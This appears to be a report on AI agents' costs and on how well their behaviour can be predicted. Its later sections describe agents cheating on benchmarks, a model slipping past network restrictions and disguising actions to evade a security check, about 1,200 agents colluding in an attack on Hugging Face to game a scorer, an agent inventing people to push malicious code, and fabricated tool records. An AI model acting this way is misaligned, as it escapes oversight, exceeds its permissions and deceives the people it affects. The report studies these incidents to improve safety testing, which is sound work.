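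The costs on a leaderboard can also be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs on one leaderboard from token records, and most matched the listed figures. But one run listed at $489.29 came to $41.76, apparently because some tokens were counted twice in the logs. Sixteen runs with OpenAI's o3 were listed at about five times their actual cost because the leaderboard used the price from before a cut.

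Difficult tasks also cost more than an average would suggest. The 20 tasks on which fewer than 30% of runs succeeded cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for medium tasks, which had success rates of 30% to 70%. Counting failed attempts, each success cost more than $14.60 on the hard tasks and roughly $4 to $9 on the medium ones. A company that estimates its costs from medium tasks will therefore underestimate the bill for a backlog with many hard ones.

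Trying out agents costs money too. Running all 34 on all 48 tasks cost about $5,400. A method called successive halving tests every agent on a small budget, drops the lower-scoring half and repeats. In simulations based on the recorded results, a budget of about $354 was enough, 80% of the time, to pick an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one. In the simulations, the cost of each attempt was known in advance, but a real buyer wouldn't know it.

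### How a growing context adds up

In Anchan and Sen's ledger example, the task description takes up $c_0 = 1000$ tokens and each step adds $k = 400$. Because a lone agent rereads its whole history at every step, over $L$ steps it reads

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}(c_0 + kt) = Lc_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}kL(L+1)$$

Over 100 steps, this comes to 100,000 + 2,020,000 = 2.12 million tokens, although the history never contains more than 41,000.

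If a fresh agent takes over every five steps with a 300-token summary, each agent reads the description and the summary five times (6,500 tokens), plus 6,000 tokens of its own history (400 + 800 + 1,200 + 1,600 + 2,000). Twenty agents read 250,000 tokens in total, or slightly less because the first has no summary. Doubling the number of steps would double this total but nearly quadruple the lone agent's, to 8.24 million. The chain doesn't save time through parallel work, because each agent has to wait for the one before it.

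In Anchan and Sen's model, every token an agent reads also adds to the risk of failure. Reading adds 10.6 to the lone agent's total loss but only about 1.2 to the chain's, which is why the lone agent's success rate was so much lower than the chain's (0.002% versus 16%).

### How caching changes the bill

Much of this reading is repetition, and providers can charge less for it. With prompt caching, the provider stores its computations for the start of an input and reuses them when a later call begins with exactly the same text. An agent's calls suit this well, since each one repeats the previous input and adds something at the end. Srinivasan and Menzies calculate the bill as

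$$C = (I - R - W)\,p_I + R\,p_R + W\,p_W + O\,p_O$$

where $I$ is the total number of input tokens, $R$ the number read from the cache, $W$ the number written to it and $O$ the number of output tokens. Each $p$ is the price per token of that kind.

For an invented price list, take $3 per million ordinary input tokens, $3.75 for writing to the cache, $0.30 for reading from it and $15 for output. The lone agent writes each of its 41,000 tokens to the cache once and reads the other 2.08 million from it. The chain also has to write 19 summaries, which count as output. Leaving out all other output gives these costs:

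| | Tokens read | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2.12 million | $6.36 | $0.78 |
| Fresh agent every five steps | 0.25 million | $0.83 | $0.32 |

Splitting saves $5.53 without caching but only $0.46 with it. Token totals, such as those in the earlier matched comparisons, can therefore exaggerate differences in cost. But caching doesn't shorten the context, so it doesn't reduce context degradation.

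A cache only works while the beginning of the input stays the same. If the harness edits or summarises an early part of the history, the provider has to reprocess everything after the change. At the prices above, writing text to the cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading it back, so trimming the history a little at every step can cost more than leaving it alone.

### What Anthropic's figures compare

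The 15-times and 90% figures in Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system come from different comparisons, but writers often quote them together, as if a team of agents cost 15 times as much and did 90% better.

| Figure | What it compares | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 90.2% higher score | Opus 4 directing Sonnet 4 subagents, against Opus 4 alone | An internal research test |
| About 15 times the tokens | Multi-agent systems, against ordinary chats | Anthropic's own data |
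| About 4 times the tokens | Agents, against ordinary chats | The same data |
| 80% of the variance in performance | How closely scores followed token use | BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark |
| Up to 90% less time | Parallel searches, against sequential ones | Complex research queries |

The multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, but its cost probably rose by less than that because Sonnet 4 was cheaper than Opus 4. The 90.2% gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 30 points to 57 or from 50 to 95. We can't calculate the cost of each additional correct answer without the underlying scores and costs.

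On BrowseComp, token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together accounted for 95% of the variation in performance, and token use alone accounted for 80%. The 80% is a correlation, and it doesn't mean that extra tokens produced 80% of the gain on the internal test, which had different questions. A better model can also be better value than more tokens. Anthropic found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

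The early versions also wasted effort, sometimes starting 50 subagents for a simple query. So Anthropic added guidelines to the orchestrator's instructions, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding and more than ten subagents only for complex research.

### What $220,000 bought in mathematics

FrontierMath Erdős tests how well models solve very hard maths problems on a fixed budget. It consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture and must prove or disprove it in Lean. The attempt ends when the model succeeds, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours.

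A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. One solution cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, but that estimate rests on only two successes. A 95% interval for the success rate is about 0.4% to 10%, which implies a cost of about $3,000 to $80,000 per solution.

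The researchers then made further attempts with larger budgets and various setups. These brought the number of problems Astra had solved at least once to five of the 68, and raised the total cost from roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run to over $220,000. The three additional solutions therefore cost about $200,000, or some $67,000 each. Returns clearly diminished, but these figures aren't a reliable measure of how results change with spending, because the researchers changed the setup between attempts and tried some problems more often than others.

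| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 14 successful attempts together cost less than $4,600, about 2% of the total. The other 98% went to failed attempts, including 172 completed attempts at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved. The price of a successful attempt therefore greatly understates what a discovery costs. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, made the same objection to a figure of $2,000 for results that OpenAI had announced.

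Cost varied a lot even on the same conjecture. Astra solved number 74 in all six attempts, but the most expensive attempt cost almost six times as much as the cheapest, and a $100 limit would have stopped four of them.

The harness applied the $300 limit using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. Failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. To correct for this, the researchers counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of conjecture 1. The $20,000 is apparently what the run would have cost if every failed attempt had stopped at $300, while the true cost was nearer $37,000. The budget display shown to Astra was also wrong, and Astra might have worked differently with a correct one.

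By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. More of the problems could therefore be solved than Astra's score suggests. But the new solutions didn't come from runs with the benchmark's fixed budget, so they don't show how many problems Astra could solve for a given sum.

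### Tokens per agent and tokens in total

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents, all using the same version of Kimi K2, build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. As teams grew, tokens per agent fell at first, were lowest at around eight agents for most of the applications, and then rose. Total tokens rose throughout.

The study calls the lowest point the empirical optimum, but a user pays for the total. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight used 400,000, the figure per agent would halve while the bill quadrupled. A curve of this shape appears whenever a team has some shared costs and some costs that grow faster than the team. For example, if $n$ agents use $a + bn + cn^2$ tokens in total, each uses

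$$\frac{a}{n} + b + cn$$

on average, which is lowest at $n = \sqrt{a/c}$. Adding agents spreads the shared cost $a$ more thinly until coordination, the $cn^2$ term, outweighs the benefit. Every extra agent still adds to the total. This part of the study also didn't measure the quality of the applications or how long they took, so it can't show that eight agents are the best choice for building one.

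Yuan and colleagues measured both quality and tokens for their system, SAIGE. On research reports, raising the limit from four agents to six increased the tokens read from 2.7 billion to 6.3 billion and lowered the score from 55.2 to 53.7. Keeping the limit at four but no longer letting agents look up one another's results as needed raised the tokens read to 4.0 billion and lowered the score to 53.5.

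### The price of a failure

Suppose a cheap attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $4 and succeeds 90% of the time. If attempts are independent and the user can spot every failure for free and try again, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. That is $2.00 for the cheap attempt ($1/0.5) and $4.44 for the expensive one ($4/0.9).

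If the first attempt is final and a failure does $10 of damage, the expected cost is the price of the attempt plus the chance of failure times the damage. The cheap attempt has an expected cost of $1 + 0.5 × $10 = $6, and the expensive one $4 + 0.1 × $10 = $5. The expensive attempt is better whenever a failure does more than $7.50 of damage.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because checks miss some failures or take someone's time.

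| Situation | Cheap attempt | Expensive attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Free check catches every failure; retry until one passes | $2.00 | $4.44 |
| Free check catches 80% of failures; an accepted failure costs $10 | $3.33 | $4.57 |
| No check; a failure costs $10 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| A $5 check of each attempt catches every failure; retry until one passes | $12.00 | $10.00 |

With a perfect check, the cheap attempt is the better choice only if the check costs less than $2.75. At $60 an hour, that is less than three minutes of a person's time. A cheap model with many retries can therefore be the better choice when an automated test suite checks the work, but the more accurate model is better when a person has to read the work closely.

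The same calculation shows why the token bill alone is a poor way to choose between the two systems in the ledger example. With caching, the lone agent costs $0.78 per attempt and the chain $0.32. But the lone agent succeeds 0.002% of the time and the chain 16%, so a correct ledger costs almost $40,000 with the lone agent and about $2 with the chain.

Retries don't help if the cheap agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. A better plan is then to try it once and use the expensive agent if it fails. If the expensive agent solves every task the cheap one can and 80% of the others, this plan succeeds 90% of the time for an average of $1 + 0.5 × $4 = $3, a dollar less than using the expensive agent every time. Kapoor and colleagues tested such a plan in 2024, moving from a small model to larger ones whenever the code failed a test. Their plan was more accurate than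 one of the elaborate designs, LDB with GPT-3.5, at less than half the cost.

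## How well can an agent's behaviour be predicted?

Developers can't test an agent on everything users will ask of it, so they extrapolate from simpler tests. They may look at how the model answers in a chat, watch a few short runs, or test one agent when the finished product will run hundreds. How well this works depends on what they want to predict.

### From chat to agent

Refusals are a convenient test case, because researchers can give a model the same harmful request with and without tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models that accept images, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Each request combined a short text with an image and came from one of three existing collections. The models either answered directly, without tools, or ran in a loop in which they could zoom in on the image, read any text in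 it, label its contents or run code.

All 11 models had a higher rate of failing to refuse when they had tools, on all three collections. The average rate rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. The rise was smallest for GPT-5.4 (2.3 points) and largest for GLM-5V-Turbo (12.6 points).

The models ranked in nearly the same order, though, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of failure rates (1 would mean an identical order). Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate in chat and the second lowest with tools. The chat test therefore predicted well which models would refuse most often, but it overestimated how often each would refuse.

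Failures also became more common as the number of tool calls grew, but this is weak evidence that the calls cause the failures, because a model that is going to comply anyway has more use for its tools. A fake zoom tool that always returned the original image produced a failure rate within 0.2 points of the real tool's, so new information from the tool doesn't seem to be the main cause. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer made every model refuse more often. That fits Anchan and Sen's suspicion that an instruction loses influence as it gets further from the point where the model needs it.

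Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found that chat refusals were a much worse guide to how a model behaves with tools. They wrote matching requests for chat and for models with tools, covering finance, healthcare, education and law. They used fixed rules to class tool calls as unsafe, for example if a call requested protected data or lacked a required approval. The table shows how often five open models refused harmful requests in chat and, when they refused, how often they made an unsafe tool call on the matching request.

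| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |

Llama and Qwen were almost indistinguishable in chat, but Qwen made more than twice as many unsafe tool calls. Command R made few unsafe calls because it used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

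Some of the gap may have other causes. The versions written for models with tools named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. A model that refuses a request once might also comply on another attempt, even in the same chat. These models are also small or old, and they could call a tool but didn't run in a loop. But Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cartagena and Teixeira that found a gap in the same direction.

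*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agent-like wording alone changed the refusal rates of two small models by only about two percentage points, within the margin of error. The models refused less often when they had tools, and less often still when the request called for a tool action. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also reports fewer refusals from models that could search Wikipedia or the web. Adding a safety instruction only partly reversed the drop.

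An agent can refuse fewer harmful requests without doing more harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-6 Luna alone with the same model inside DrugAgent, a harness for drug research. When researchers made harmful requests directly, the model alone explicitly refused 46.0% of the time and gave a successful harmful answer 2.7% of the time. Inside DrugAgent, those rates fell to 8.7% and 1.3%. An agent that doesn't refuse may still fail to do what the user asked, so predicting harm requires measuring what the agent did.

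### One model, two scores

Even when a model is tested with tools, its score can depend on the harness. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On games the model solved in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens and ran almost four times as fast with the Provider Adapter.

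The difference between harnesses misled reporters, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Widely repeated coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. The newer model therefore accounts for about 55 points of the apparent 92-point improvement, and the change of harness accounts for the other 37.

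OpenAI had found the same effect with Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of dropping them raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in this result because both settings belong to its own software, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra make it more credible.

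Neither harness gives the model's true score. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them alike. But a company that wants to know how an agent will do in its own product should test the model in the harness that product uses. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists separating the model's contribution from the harness's as an open problem.

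### When an agent cheats on the test

A score also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. On some tasks the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any public model previously tested in the same harness.

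If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR excludes attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rises to 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then have no data and the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs.

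METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. To judge Sol's abilities, it relied more on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend across models. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the state of the art.

Someone who needs a job done as instructed should count cheating as failure. But the horizon measured that way may not apply to another product. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Changing the instructions could therefore raise or lower the measured horizon even if the model's skill stayed the same.

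### From short runs to long ones

A long run gives an agent more opportunities to do something unwanted. If the chance is one in a thousand at every step, the action will occur in 2% of 20-step runs and 86% of 2,000-step runs. A tester who knew the chance per step could allow for this. Prediction is harder when the agent does something in a long run that it would never do in a short one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that did things that had not appeared in tests before deployment. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and a limited number of people inside the company were using it. OpenAI paused access to it after seeing this behaviour.

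In one run, a model working on a public benchmark was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which said to submit results to a public code repository. After about an hour, it found a way around restrictions that should have blocked its access to the outside world. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. A half-hour test of the new model would have ended before the breach, and testers couldn't have predicted it from longer tests of the earlier models.

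In another run, a security check stopped the model from recovering other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model disguised its actions to get past the check, and openly said that was why. OpenAI points out that every step in a run can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. More generally, parts that look harmless one at a time can add up to a task a model would refuse as a whole.

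OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs. When it trained the long-running model to remember them better, the model followed its instructions for longer. OpenAI gives examples but no rates, so its account is good evidence that long runs can lead to new behaviour, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Drifting from the goal

An agent can also gradually depart from the goal in its instructions, which is called goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated goal drift in agents over more than 100,000 tokens of context. All of them drifted more when a long task required them to adapt and something in the environment pushed them towards another goal. Agents of different ability varied widely in how well they kept to the original goal.

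Newer models do better on this kind of test, but an agent's starting context can undo the improvement. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation and were told to maximise its profits. Most recent models kept to this goal under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from it, they often drifted too. A model could therefore pass a test that starts with a clean history and still drift in a product where it inherits another agent's work.

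A short test of obedience isn't a reliable substitute for testing drift directly. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that how well models respect the ranking of their instructions, for example by putting the developer's rules ahead of a user's request, was a poor predictor of which models would resist drift.

Resistance to drift isn't always reassuring. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that an agent that can't hold on to a goal for long will also find it hard to carry out a long deception. OpenAI's long-running model had the opposite problem, because it kept pursuing a result after it should have stopped. A test of long runs should therefore record which restrictions the agent respects, as well as how faithfully it pursues its goal.

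### From one agent to 1,200

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and set up a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

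Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the benchmark. They were trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and the attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but they joined because they thought it would help the group.

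A test of a single agent doesn't show how it will behave in a group. On the board, agents gave one another work, and nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received assignments that led back to the same coordinating agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. METR judges, without a controlled comparison, that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it had run for a very long time. METR adds that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period that METR examined.

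The 1,200 agents influenced one another, so the fact that 700 joined the attack doesn't mean that an agent has a 58% chance of joining one. Hundreds switched to the attack after one agent found a promising approach and another confirmed that it worked. If the first agent had failed, perhaps none would have joined. If the agents had each decided independently with a 58% probability, between about 665 and 735 would have joined almost every time. The incident therefore counts as one observation for predicting how often groups of agents do this.

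METR couldn't repeat the situation because it had no access to the main model involved. Its investigators spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts. They had to examine most of these with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also created false records of tool use in about 7% of the transcripts, all on a small scale as far as METR could see. The investigation is strong evidence that isolated agents can form a large group, but it can't show how likely this is to happen again.

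### What ten clean runs can show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident later that month, while testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

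The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. If that were the true rate and the runs were independent, the chance that ten test runs would show nothing is

$$\left(1 - \frac{10}{122}\right)^{10} \approx 0.43$$

A small test would have a 43% chance of missing behaviour that occurs in one run out of twelve. A tester would need about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The average also hides large differences between models.

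| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | Chance of none in ten runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 75% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | unknown |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 43% |

The zero for the other five models doesn't mean that their true rate is zero. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ clean runs, set the chance of seeing nothing to 5%:

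$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For the five models together, 44 clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to about 7%. If the runs were divided evenly, each model had only about nine, which is consistent with a rate of up to almost 30% for that model.

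By the same calculation, the rate could still be nearly 10% after 30 clean attempts, the usual minimum in Hägele and colleagues' experiments. It could be 1% after 300 clean attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. Even 0.1% may be too high for a widely used product. If users start a million runs a day, an action with a probability of one in 10,000 will happen about 100 times a day, and it takes about 30,000 clean test runs to rule out a rate that high. Those tests would cost $60,000 at $2 per run, roughly the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and $9 million at $300 per run, the limit for each attempt in FrontierMath Erdős.

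All these figures assume that the runs are independent, but AISI's weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected line of activity. If the correlation between any two runs were only 0.1, the formula for the effective number of votes would make 122 runs worth about nine independent ones:

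$$\frac{122}{1 + 121 \times 0.1} \approx 9.3$$

The 0.1 is invented, since AISI doesn't publish a correlation. But even a weak connection between runs makes an estimated rate much less certain.

### Test runs and ordinary use

A rate measured in a test also applies only to runs under similar conditions, however large the sample. AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. These conditions probably made unsanctioned actions more common than they would be in ordinary use, but some agents took such actions even when they had the instructions they needed.

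Other features of a test can make an agent look safer than it is. A sealed environment contains no real people to deceive. Testing one agent alone can't show what happens when it finds others. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. METR observed substantial awareness of the evaluation in GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with the real world and when they thought it was fictional.

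These influences work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured how large they are. AISI's 8.2% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for a different setting. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

### Why averages are easier to forecast

An agent's average success is much easier to predict than a rare action, because every run adds to the estimate. Tests that give a good estimate of how useful an agent is can therefore provide almost no information about its worst behaviour. Suppose a company tests an agent once on each of 500 representative tasks and it succeeds on half. The true success rate is probably within about four points of 50%. But if the agent also has a one-in-a-thousand chance per run of doing something dangerous, there is a 61% chance that it won't do so in any of the 500 runs.

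Choosing between options can be easier than predicting how well each will perform. The equation from Kim and colleagues picked the best arrangement of agents for 87% of held-out configurations, even though it predicted success rates poorly. Takehi and colleagues' chat tests put the models in nearly the right order but underestimated how often they failed to refuse. Both results come from familiar kinds of task. Gupta and colleagues' results for Llama and Qwen show that even a ranking can be wrong when it is based on refusals in text and applied to the contents of tool calls.

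Most of the evidence used to predict a single agent's behaviour isn't available for groups. A benchmark can give hundreds of separate results for single agents, but an experiment with 1,200 interacting agents gives only one result for the group. Adding up the agents' individual tendencies doesn't make up for the missing results, because what each agent does depends on what the others have found. More broadly, Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

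### Can better tests close the gap?

Testers can probably predict rare behaviours, at least partly, because these often happen under recognisable conditions that testers can concentrate on. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks are impossible, and the agent exceeds its permissions on 48% of these and never on the others. The overall rate is about 0.5%, so a hundred ordinary test runs would have a 62% chance of showing no violations. A hundred runs on impossible tasks would measure the 48% to within about ten percentage points, and the tester could then multiply by 1% to estimate the overall rate.

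After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards it has in production, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Sol's result shows that a well-aimed test can make unwanted behaviour easy to observe. OpenAI also reports that its long-running model behaved more safely in actual use when it improved on tests derived from earlier incidents.

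Astra's 0% is encouraging for this kind of situation, but the true rate may not be zero, since even 100 clean attempts would be consistent with a rate of up to 3%. The result is also weak evidence about situations unlike those in the test. Testers can concentrate on a trigger only if they know what it is. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear at the time whether models with safety training needed that instruction.

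Scores can also become harder to interpret as they improve. Chen and colleagues warn that developers may train and test agents with measures that share assumptions about what counts as progress. A model could then improve on both without becoming more reliable elsewhere. METR raises a related concern about Sol's successors. If they show far less undesirable behaviour, an ordinary test before release can't show whether they have become safer or learned to avoid detection.

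Testing more groups of agents, longer runs and real harnesses would still improve forecasts. Researchers could start the same group many times and measure how often it forms an unsanctioned plan. They could also restart long runs shortly before a known breach, as OpenAI did when it replayed a small set of earlier situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so a useful estimate would need many replays of each situation.

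OpenAI doesn't expect to anticipate everything through testing, and also uses limited releases and a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. Monitoring can limit the damage from an action that nobody predicted, if it works quickly enough. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of detection, and is now adding monitoring that can block such actions during a run.
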